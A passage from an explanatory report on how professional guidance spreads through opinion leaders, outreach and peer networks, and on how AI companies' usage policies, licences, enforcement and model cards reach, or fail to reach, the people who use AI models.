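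The trials that reported numbers had about 3,000 clinicians between them, so many were probably small, which may exaggerate the advantage over printed materials.

Most of the trials found their opinion leaders by the sociometric method, which means asking everyone in a group whose advice they seek and choosing the people named most often. Suppose a hospital asks 40 staff whom they would go to with a question about an AI tool. Six might name the head of IT, four the official AI lead, and 17 a ward pharmacist who has no title but always answers. The pharmacist is the opinion leader, and managers might never have thought of her. Researchers can also ask a few well-placed people to nominate leaders, which is quicker. But so few trials used methods other than the sociometric one that Cochrane's reviewers couldn't tell whether they work as well.

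Employees who volunteer as AI champions care about the subject, but their colleagues don't necessarily come to them for advice. Nobody seems to have tested whether volunteers have the same effect as the people a sociometric survey would pick. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, 2020) describes interviews with 26 practitioners, 11 of whom did their responsible AI work in time they volunteered outside their official jobs. A few described stress.

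The reviewers learned even less about what the leaders did, because most trials described it poorly. An employer that wanted to copy the result wouldn't know whether to have the pharmacist give a talk, visit each colleague or check her own AI-written letters where others can see. The reviewers also couldn't say whether a team of leaders works better than a single leader.

### Visits from a trained outsider

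In an educational outreach visit, a trained person goes to a clinician's workplace to talk about how the clinician practises. This is sometimes called academic detailing, after the "detailing" visits that drug companies' sales representatives make. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers 69 trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. In the 28 trials in its main comparison, visits raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by a median of 5.6 percentage points compared with no visits, or about one more patient in 18.

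| Behaviour | Comparisons | Median gain (points) | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Prescribing | 17 | 4.8 | 3.0 to 6.5 |
| Other, such as screening tests | 17 | 6.0 | 3.6 to 16.0 |

Visits seem more dependable than most of the alternatives. Three quarters of the comparisons showed gains of at least 3 points, whereas a quarter of the feedback trials showed no gain or a decline. In eight trials that compared visits with another approach, usually audit and feedback, visits did slightly better. But they are slow, since one visitor who sees five people a day needs 40 working days to reach 200. Only three trials tested whether seeing people in groups works as well, and their results were mixed.

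The reviewers' search ended in March 2007, so none of these trials is recent. Neither review provides direct evidence about AI. An AI company could send engineers to visit its customers' teams, or an employer could send someone to visit its own offices. A trial of either would be easy to design, because the visitor could start with randomly chosen teams.

### Learning by taking part

The trials treat influence as something one person does to others. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning researcher Etienne Wenger attributed it to the whole group, for which they introduced the term "community of practice". They compared accounts of how people learn trades, including tailoring in Liberia, midwifery in Mexico and butchery in American supermarkets.

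A new tailor began by finishing garments that others had made, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. Later he sewed the pieces together, and he learned to cut cloth last, because a mistake there wastes the most material. By then he had handled many finished garments and knew what he was aiming for. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation. The newcomer does real work at the edge of the trade, where mistakes do little harm, and the others accept him as a future member.

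This kind of learning fails when newcomers can't see the work. Some apprentice butchers spent their days at a wrapping machine, where they couldn't watch the skilled butchers cut meat. Much AI use is similarly hidden. A senior analyst checks a chatbot's figures alone at a screen, and the new recruit sees only the finished report. The recruit can't tell whether anybody checked it, and has to guess at the descriptive norm.

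In *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr describes his study of technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox. The company gave them manuals that led step by step from an error code to a repair, but the machines often broke down in ways the manuals didn't cover. To deal with these breakdowns, the technicians told one another stories about difficult faults, often over meals. In one case, a technician and a specialist worked on a machine whose error codes made no sense. They swapped stories about earlier breakdowns while they tested it, until they found an explanation that fitted, and the episode became another of the technicians' stories.

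Xerox later built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and other technicians checked. Its written guidance came from colleagues and dealt with problems they had met, unlike a manual from head office.

### Mindlines

Doctors also learn by talking to one another. *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”* (Gabbay and le May, 2004) draws on two years of observing and interviewing clinicians in two English general practices. Gabbay and le May developed their account in one practice, with nine doctors, three nurses and their colleagues, and checked it in the other. They chose highly regarded practices, so incompetence can't explain what they saw.

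The clinicians Gabbay and le May studied hardly ever looked anything up in a guideline. *Exploring How Evidence is Used in Care Through an Organizational Ethnography* quotes the finding that they normally thought this "neither necessary nor helpful" in their daily work. They relied on "mindlines", unwritten guidelines that people carry in their heads and reinforce in conversation. Clinicians built them partly from brief reading, but mainly from training, experience and dealings with colleagues, opinion leaders, patients and drug company representatives.

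*10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) reviewed 340 papers that cited or used the idea of mindlines. In one, general surgeons turned to colleagues before the internet, educational meetings or the library. In another, family doctors prescribed from a personal list of familiar drugs, which they updated through experience and their contacts. But the term did not appear in 195 of the papers, and only 28 were mainly about how to help groups form good mindlines. One critic, Glasziou, worried that mindlines could carry false evidence as easily as true, and asked how to get valid ideas into them without losing the wisdom of experience.

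Two practices are a small sample, and observing how doctors reach decisions may not show whether the decisions are good. A doctor who never opens a guideline may still follow it because a partner read it and mentioned it. This complicates measuring the reach of AI guidance by counting downloads. If one person in a team reads the policy and explains it to nine others, the count is one but the policy has reached ten people, nine of whom have heard only that person's version.

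### Catheter infections in Michigan

The Michigan intensive-care project is the best-studied attempt to change practice through a large group of colleagues. Intensive-care patients often have a central line, a narrow tube that runs into a large vein near the heart and can let bacteria into the blood. Staff can prevent many of these infections with five precautions:

- wash their hands
- clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic
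- use full sterile coverings while inserting the line
- choose the vein under the collarbone where possible
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs

A team from Johns Hopkins University and the state hospital association recruited 103 intensive-care units. Before the project, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days (one catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average fell to 2.3 within three months and 1.4 after eighteen. At those rates, a unit that always had ten patients with catheters would go from about 28 infections a year to about five.

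The project had no comparison group, and the hospitals reported their own figures. Later research suggests the improvement was probably real. Deaths in hospital fell more in 95 participating hospitals than in 364 others nearby, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. Hospitals in a randomised trial of the same programme elsewhere also improved faster than the general trend.

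Popular accounts credit a simple checklist for the Michigan project's success. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) call this a myth in *Explaining Michigan*. Their team of three social scientists and two of the project's leaders worked out afterwards why it had succeeded. Their explanation includes four separate points.

The checklist covered the five precautions, and each unit wrote its own version, which had to keep the main principles. It served as both a reminder and a record of whether the doctor had taken each step.

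Forty units joined the project's network at first, and others asked to join as word spread, until it covered 85% of the state's intensive-care beds. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that staying out became embarrassing. Hundreds of people joined weekly conference calls for the first six to eight weeks, and up to 500 came to residential workshops, which came to include a cocktail hour and T-shirts listing all the hospitals. The units increasingly ran the meetings themselves and told one another how they had dealt with uncooperative colleagues. The leaders also told the story of Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Her story made an abstract harm concrete, as did the sticky stories that Nahar and colleagues tested.

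Every unit sent its infection rate to the project team each month and saw how it compared with the others, whose names were hidden. Many staff had assumed that infections were an unavoidable part of intensive care, but the figures showed that some units had far fewer. If a unit didn't send its data, the project's leaders called the hospital's chief executive. A unit that still refused would have had to leave the project, but none did.

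A nurse watched every insertion and could stop the doctor if he skipped a step. This went against the usual etiquette, and nurses said they didn't want their "heads bitten off". So senior doctors asked nurses to challenge them, and the project's leaders invited nurses to ring them if a doctor wouldn't listen. No nurse ever rang, but several reported that threatening to ring had worked. Some doctors rang to complain that the project was stirring up a revolt among nurses.

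This explanation has obvious weaknesses. Nobody observed the units while the project was running, and two of the people explaining its success had led it.

### The English version

England tried to repeat the project between April 2009 and March 2011. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *Matching Michigan* that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, almost exactly the Michigan figure. But units joined in stages, and those still waiting improved just as fast. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement. The programme may have helped a little more than this suggests, because the waiting units knew it was coming.

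For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which took part in the Matching Michigan programme. They found that the programme had transformed practice in one unit, boosted existing efforts in five, and made little difference in 11.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Each unit wrote its own, and a nurse completed it during the procedure | 8 of 17 units understood that staff should use it during the procedure, and 2 always did |
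| Network | Regular calls, and workshops every six months for all units | Two training days for each group of units, with few people on the calls |
| Measurement | Project asked infection-control staff from outside the unit to report rates | Units chose their own method, and 3 of 17 displayed their rates |
| Challenge | Nurses could stop doctors, with the leaders' backing | Depended on the senior doctors in each unit |
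| Run by | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |

The checklist seems to have been the least important part, at least in England by then. Staff in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, knew the precautions, and hygiene during insertions was mostly very good even where nobody used a checklist properly. The health department had been promoting much the same precautions since 2007, and the English units started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, so they had less to gain.

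The measurements helped only where people believed them. Staff in the transformed unit had thought they were doing well, and high figures shocked them into changing. Elsewhere, doctors dismissed high figures as bad data or took low ones as proof that they needn't do anything. They had some reason to doubt the figures, because units varied widely in how often they took blood samples, and a unit that tests less finds fewer infections. The health service set up a national programme in 2011 to measure these infections in a standard way, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

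Staff in almost every unit believed that their own practice was normal. The network was weak and the units hardly met, so nobody corrected them.

The best unit and the worst moments elsewhere differed in who could challenge whom. In the transformed unit, senior nurses watched the insertions at first because they had the confidence to interrupt. The consultants had nurses watch them too, so that junior staff could see that the rules applied to everyone. In another unit, a junior doctor had put in lines wearing only gloves when working with a particular consultant, "because that's how he does it".

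Nobody knows how much each part contributed, because the unit that changed most combined a determined leader, credible data and nurses who could speak up. A trial could separate their effects by adding one part at a time to randomly chosen units. Until someone runs that trial, letting junior staff challenge senior staff looks like the part most worth copying in AI work, where it takes little effort. For example, a law firm could let paralegals refuse to file a brief until someone has looked up every case it cites, and the senior partner could be the first to follow the rule.

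### Groups that teach bad habits

Li and colleagues (2009), in *Use of communities of practice in business and health care sectors*, found no health care study that met their criteria for measuring an effect. The groups called communities of practice also varied enormously, from informal networks to formal classes. Trials are hard to run because a group that grows out of people's liking for one another is hard to assign at random. Without them, the case for communities of practice rests on how plausible the descriptions are.

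Communities of practice can also pass on bad practice. In a Tanzanian study that Wieringa and Greenhalgh discuss, clinicians diagnosed malaria far too often despite national guidelines on diagnosing fevers. They shared the beliefs that malaria was easier to diagnose than the alternatives, that patients accepted the diagnosis more readily, and that missing a case was indefensible. Trainees already held these beliefs, so they had learned what their community practised. In the shadow security interviews, an employee likewise learned from a colleague how to get files past the company's filter.

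In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can gradually come to accept warning signs. After an early space shuttle flight, engineers found scorching on the rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. They studied the damage and judged it acceptable, since the shuttle had come home safely. More flights came back with damage, and each one made it seem more normal. On a cold morning in January 1986 the seals failed, and seven people died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed their procedures for reviewing risk, and that the problem was what they had come to regard as an ordinary result.

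The same could happen to a rule about checking AI output. Suppose that one AI-written letter in 500 contains a harmful error, and a team sends ten letters a week without checking them. Over 50 weeks it would send 500 letters, and about 37% of such teams would send none with a harmful error. Their experience would suggest that checking was a waste of time, and new recruits would learn from them to skip it.

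Contact with other groups is one defence against poor norms, because people who see how others work may notice that their own habits are unusual. This works only if the other groups have better habits. If every team in a company skips a safety check, a workshop for all the teams will reinforce the belief that skipping it is normal.

### Learning responsible AI at work

In *Learning about responsible AI on-the-job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues found that AI practitioners learn about responsible AI through their work. This looks much like the learning Lave and Wenger described. Practitioners can also learn the wrong things this way, since a newcomer who copies a colleague's mistaken fix for bias can pass it on to others.

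Interviews are also a poor way to study this kind of learning, because people often can't say where they picked up a habit. Only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people and question them as they work.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an attempt to organise the learning at a German startup that makes AI tools for industrial training, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. About ten people worked there in development and related roles. The company wanted to prepare for the European Union's AI Act, which carries penalties, but its products didn't count as high-risk. Most of the rules in question therefore weren't binding on it and worked for this team much like written guidance.

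The researchers reduced the legal text to 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes on these requirements, the most time the company's leaders would pay for. Small groups wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what they might do next. Then everyone charted the ideas by impact and effort.

The team reacted to the requirements in three ways. Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. For example, the Act calls for automatic logs, and they had been planning to install a logging tool to trace customers' errors. Other requirements, such as telling users that they were dealing with an AI, described existing practice and needed only a check and a written record. The rest, including technical documentation and a formal risk process, looked like paperwork for auditors, and the team rated them high effort and low impact on the chart.

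After the workshop, one participant wrote, "I now see governance less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and money. The researchers followed the work for eight weeks and reported progress on three of the requirements, including the logging tool. This is weak evidence that the workshop changed anything, since the team had already wanted the tool and there was no comparison team. The participants were also answering questions from a colleague whose job was to promote governance.

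Still, the workshop let developers hear one another say which rules their systems already met, which a circular from the governance officer couldn't have done. They could judge this because they knew how their own systems worked. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos noticed that the developers took a requirement more seriously if they could see that it helped users or themselves. An employer could test the workshop's effect cheaply by giving it to half of its teams, emailing the same 14 requirements to the other half, and counting the changes each group made within a year.

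### Is there a gap between principles and practice?

Writers on responsible AI often describe a "principle-practice gap", in which organisations publish principles that developers fail to carry out. Some researchers think this picture is wrong. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that Ruster and Davis (2025) did fieldwork with three AI startups and concluded that principles and practices are "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving".

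*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) bases its argument on 14 interviews with people who design, study or oversee AI systems meant to detect human trafficking or support its victims. Nearly everyone in that field is committed to preventing harm, so indifference or greed can't easily explain why they act differently. Some of these systems scan online adverts for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in adverts by sex workers who work by choice. An investigator may worry most about missing a victim, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about exposing people to the police. Both can sincerely endorse the principle "avoid harm", but it doesn't tell them which adverts to flag.

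Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace an ethical concern through four stages. Someone has to notice it, judge it important enough to act on, and be in a position to act, and then the concern has to become part of the software or the rules around it. The sequence resembles Pathman's four steps, but Pathman's model starts from a fixed recommendation and measures how many people reach the last step. In Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account, people work out what the principle requires as they go, and their profession and employer influence what they notice.

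If they are right, adherence is the wrong measure for broad principles, because there is no agreed act to count. A company can't measure what share of its engineers "follow" its fairness principle until those engineers have decided what fairness means for their product. Better publicity wouldn't help them decide, but a conversation with the people affected might.

The argument fits some guidance much better than the rest. When researchers didn't disclose that they had used AI to write, or lawyers filed invented cases, they failed to do a specific act that the rule required, and "gap" seems a fair word for that. The interviews also come from a field with unusually strong commitments and a contested subject, whereas a scheduling-app developer who has never thought about who might be harmed hasn't reached a different understanding of the principle. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also recruited 11 of their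 14 participants through professional connections or referrals.

### What a shared text adds

Opinion leaders and communities still need something to pass on. The trials Cochrane reviewed measured whether clinicians followed recommendations that already existed in writing, so the documents may account for part of the effect attributed to opinion leaders. The Ontario trials couldn't have detected such a contribution, because doctors received a message by mail and nobody was assigned to teach from it.

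Written guidance also gives junior staff something to appeal to. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that Michigan's nurses felt safe to speak up because the evidence behind the five precautions was so strong. In the English units that the programme boosted, leaders used it to ask for money and to persuade reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. One senior nurse said the programme "was merely a hook" for changes the staff already wanted. An AI usage policy could do the same for an analyst whose manager wants to send out an unchecked report, because it is easier to tell a manager that the policy requires a qualified person to review the report than to say that you don't trust their judgement.

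The wording has to be definite enough to use in an argument. One of the startup's developers said that the legal requirements "could mean everything and nothing", and nobody can win an argument by citing requirements that vague. Michigan's leaders made their programme both definite and flexible by specifying which parts every unit must keep and leaving the rest to local choice.

A weak item can also discredit the strong ones around it. The English programme told doctors to wear hats and masks while inserting a line. Some consultants thought there was little evidence for this and complained about the hats, and one said he certainly wouldn't ask his juniors to wear them.

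## Usage policies of AI companies

An analyst who cites a usage policy to her manager needs a rule definite enough to settle the argument. AI companies' policies contain some rules this definite, but many others leave room for dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies in November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024.

### What the policies prohibit and require

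Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit malware, weapons development, fraud, harassment and the sexual exploitation of children. Their policies differ more on politics, work for governments and decisions about people.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | A qualified person must review AI recommendations in 11 areas, from credit to asylum | A person must review high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, with 12 examples |
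| Telling people about AI | Chatbot users, and people who receive advice or decisions, must know that AI was involved | No general duty, but a tool can't claim professional credentials |
| Police work | Prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions such as whom to arrest | Allows uses that OpenAI has approved |
| Politics | Prohibits deception, such as fake endorsements | Prohibits campaigning and lobbying |

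The customer has to do the difficult part of human review. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one, but the customer chooses that person and decides how long they spend on each case. For example, a letting agency that uses Claude to rank people who apply for flats could give an experienced agent two minutes or two seconds per applicant. The policy requires only that the agent "meaningfully review" the ranking.

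Anthropic limits the rule to cases where a mistake could hurt someone. Claude can explain tenancy law in general or draft internal notes without a reviewer. Where the law permits, an insurer can also pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation, since the decision is wholly in the customer's favour. These exemptions reduce the time people spend following the rule, much as Herley recommended for security advice.

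Published usage policies contain only some of the rules. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case. Outsiders usually can't read those contracts.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the widest survey, but it is two and a half years old. It coded the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had the most, with 69. OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Disinformation appeared in 26 policies, child abuse in 21, and weapons in only seven. These counts include only explicit mentions. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, so the nine that didn't mention child abuse still prohibited it.

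*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five companies in November 2025, using 15 broad categories. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. All five had rules on illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform.

A rule can have little effect on the product. xAI prohibits users from endangering children and had said it would suspend people who made sexual images of children. Davidson and colleagues report that users of its chatbot, Grok, nevertheless made at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children in under three weeks from 25 December 2025.

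### How many people read the terms

When the letting agency signs up for Claude, someone clicks a button to accept the terms. The agency is then required to review rankings, whether or not anyone there has read that requirement.

Nobody seems to have tested how many people read AI usage policies, but researchers have tested other online terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join an invented social network called NameDrop. About 74% agreed to its privacy policy without opening it. All the students were then shown the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on them on average, and half spent 14 seconds or less. The researchers had planted one clause that made users hand over their first-born child as payment and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency,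 and 98% of the students missed them.

Older people did little better. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), 77.6% of 500 Americans aged 50 or over skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". In an earlier survey by other researchers, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies.

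These participants were taking a survey and may have cared less than usual about what they signed, but people shopping for real software read even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it.

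Someone who reads 250 words a minute and spends 51 seconds on a document reads about 210 words. Anthropic's usage policy is well over 3,000 words long, and its first prohibition comes after more than 400, so this person would stop during the introduction. Users have other documents to read as well. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, lists separate Terms of Use, Service Terms, Usage Policies and Service Credit Terms for OpenAI alone.

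Business customers probably read more of the usage policies than individuals do, because a lawyer may check a contract before the firm signs it. Klyman expects companies to comply more often than individuals because they fear legal trouble, though he doesn't measure this. But the lawyer who reads the policy is unlikely to be the person who uses the AI, such as an agent ranking tenants.

Shorter text, shown where people need it, might help. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which almost 80% of 64 people ticked a box to accept a policy without opening the link to it. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself and spent nearly a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it but far more than most people spent on the linked version. Similarly, when a customer describes a tenant-ranking tool, an AI company could show them just the paragraph about housing decisions.

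### Passing the rules on

The letting agency may buy its ranking tool from a software firm that gets Claude through a cloud provider, and never deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy still applies to the agency's staff, but they may not know that the tool uses Claude. They will learn of the rule only if the software firm repeats it in its own terms or builds a review step into the tool. If the firm puts the rule in its terms and the staff read them as often as software shoppers do, one or two people in 1,000 will see it.

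Cloud providers face a related problem because they sell models from several developers with different policies. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of his 127 categories. Much of this gap exists because some policies have more restrictions than others. A policy with 69 restrictions must differ from one with 20 on at least 49 categories. Amazon would still have needed separate filters for many of the extra rules, and Klyman found little evidence that companies in this position had built them.

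Since 20 November, platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval, but firms that only build the models into their own applications don't need it.

### Detection and bans

A usage policy is meant to persuade honest users to comply. It also gives the company grounds to cut off people who never intended to comply, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether they read it.

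OpenAI has relied more on this second job over time. It used to review developers' applications before launch, but in October 2022 it let developers who followed its policies launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing each application would presumably have been impossible at the scale OpenAI reached soon afterwards, when it released ChatGPT.

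The companies now detect most misuse with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers, each checking conversations for one kind of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, along with human review of some flagged content and penalties ranging from a warning to account closure. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a gentler process in which the company notifies people of a confirmed violation and may restrict their accounts if they repeat it. All three companies accept appeals.

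Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. The number rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

Anthropic's total of banned accounts covers breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on where Claude is available, so someone who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who asked for malware. One person can also open many accounts, so the total isn't a count of people. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by rule or publish the number of accounts it could have banned. The rise in bans might therefore reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

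Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic's bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%, according to its January 2026 figures. In the first half of 2026, it overturned 42,000 after 398,000 appeals, or nearly 11%. If all 11.4 million bans were wrong at that rate, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case have the most reason to appeal, though some of them won't bother.

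OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for closed accounts. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* introduces more detailed data, but only for the European Union. Those data count warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Klyman noted in 2024 that Google had not disclosed any enforcement action under its policy.

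A banned user can also switch to a competitor, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. Classifiers analyze only the conversation. A letting agency that skips the human review sends Claude the same requests as one that does it properly, so this breach is almost invisible to Anthropic.

Strict enforcement can also catch people with good intentions. In the research Klyman reviewed, none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its rules, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to punish safety work. OpenAI's current policy still prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic permits security research that a system's owner has authorised, and lets some users apply for looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

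### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, people can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or ban these users, so its main way to control use is the licence.

Some developers release models under behavioural-use licences, which let people copy and adapt a model but prohibit certain uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found these licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. Open-source licences, which by definition don't restrict use, covered 61.5%.

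The main penalty for breaching a usage policy is losing the right to use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists the penalty as termination for Meta's Llama 4 and restricted use for Google's Gemma. Neither penalty stops a copy already on someone's laptop from working. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't refer to it and the models come with an open-source licence. Someone who downloads Qwen could easily never learn that the policy exists.

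Behavioural-use licences may also be legally unenforceable, because they depend on copyright and Klyman points out that it's unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. He cites an argument that a developer couldn't sue someone who got the model from another user. He still thinks the licences have some effect, because companies avoid legal risk and most people don't want to do what the licences prohibit.

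Many of the terms disappear when people reuse a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models, 364,000 datasets and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a more permissive licence.

The same thing happens when people adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, ranked licences by how early they tended to appear in a line of adapted models. Seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive, mostly versions of the Llama and Gemma licences, and the later ones tended to be more open. The researchers infer that developers feel the pressure to be open more strongly than the fear of being sued.

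Carelessness would produce the same pattern, though. A developer who picks a familiar licence from a menu may never have opened the original model's licence. If so, software could fix much of the problem. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. A site like Hugging Face could run a similar check on each upload and copy the original model's restrictions into the new licence by default.

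A lost clause does not always lead to harmful use, and some of the lost clauses may have concerned commercial rights rather than safety. But the next developer who builds on the application gets no notice of the rule, even if they would have followed it.

### What could support each kind of rule

A company can build some rules into its product, so they work even if nobody reads them, but other rules depend on people the company never deals with. Companies already use the filters listed in the right-hand column. The other measures there are suggestions.

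| Rule | Can the AI company see a breach? | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't write malware | Often, in the conversation | Filters that block the request |
| Tell people that a chatbot is an AI | Sometimes | A notice that appears unless the developer replaces it with another |
| Have a person review high-stakes actions | Seldom | Software that holds the action until somebody releases it |
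| Make sure the reviewer is qualified and reads the output | Almost never | Audits by the employer, and the reviewer's profession |
| Don't pass off AI work as your own | Seldom | The norms of universities and journals |

The notice about chatbots is the easiest to turn into a default. It doesn't have to name Claude, and Anthropic could include it in the starter code that developers copy. Developers who wanted to hide the AI could still delete the notice, but those who had never read the policy would comply with it anyway.

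Requiring someone to approve an action before it goes ahead would guarantee a click, but the approval prompts in coding agents show that a click can mean little. An AI company could also give its business customers feedback, such as a monthly report telling a software firm what share of its users' requests the filters had blocked, alongside the rate at similar firms with the fewest blocked requests. The company already has the data, and could send the report to a random half of its customers to test whether it lowers their rates. Firms would have to be compared with others in the same business, because a security firm doing legitimate work would look bad on this measure. Closer monitoring would also mean more scrutiny of private conversations, which Klyman lists among the drawbacks of enforcement.

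Neither measure could show whether the reviewer thought about the case. For that, a company has to rely on norms that other people maintain, as Anthropic does when it requires a licensed reviewer wherever the law does. A doctor who would be ashamed to sign an unread letter will probably check Claude's drafts too, whatever the policy requires. A letting agent may not belong to a profession with such a norm, and whether the rule works then depends on the agency.

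Companies can also undercut their own rules with the products they sell. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Under its service terms at the time, its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Davidson and colleagues consider the product and the terms somewhat at odds. General health information isn't a diagnosis, but a user with a rash may not see the difference, and is far less likely to have read the terms than to have seen the product.

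## Model cards

A model card is meant to give users the facts they need to choose a model well and use it within its limits, whereas a usage policy sets rules for them. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to cases where the public discovered a model's faults only after its release. For example, face recognition software had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She went on to show that such software made a disproportionate number of mistakes with darker-skinned women.

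A card was meant to be one or two pages long, with nine sections. The examples below come from a card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer writes | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made it, when, and which version it is | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Suitable and out-of-scope uses | Finding smiling photos, but not judging emotions |
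| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect accuracy | Age, gender, skin type, camera, lighting |
| Metrics | How the developer measures mistakes | Rates of four kinds of error |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested it on | Photos of celebrities |
| Training data | What the developer trained it on | Other photos from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | More false "smiling" verdicts for older men |
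| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and precautions | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests | No results by skin type |

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that having to report results for each group would make developers think about a model's limits and find problems before release. They also hoped that users would compare models and avoid unsuitable ones. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the cards' list of out-of-scope uses. Another sample card covers software that scores online comments for toxicity. The software's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one did much better. A team that wrote a card before each launch might catch such biases sooner.

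The proposal included no evidence that cards would have either effect, and Mitchell and colleagues asked for research on how people use them. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

### System cards

Leading AI companies also publish much longer documents, usually called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, it would take more than three hours to read. System cards typically report whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, whether it deceives people, and how well the company's safeguards work. The names are used loosely, and Google DeepMind calls its documents model cards even when they cover some of these subjects.

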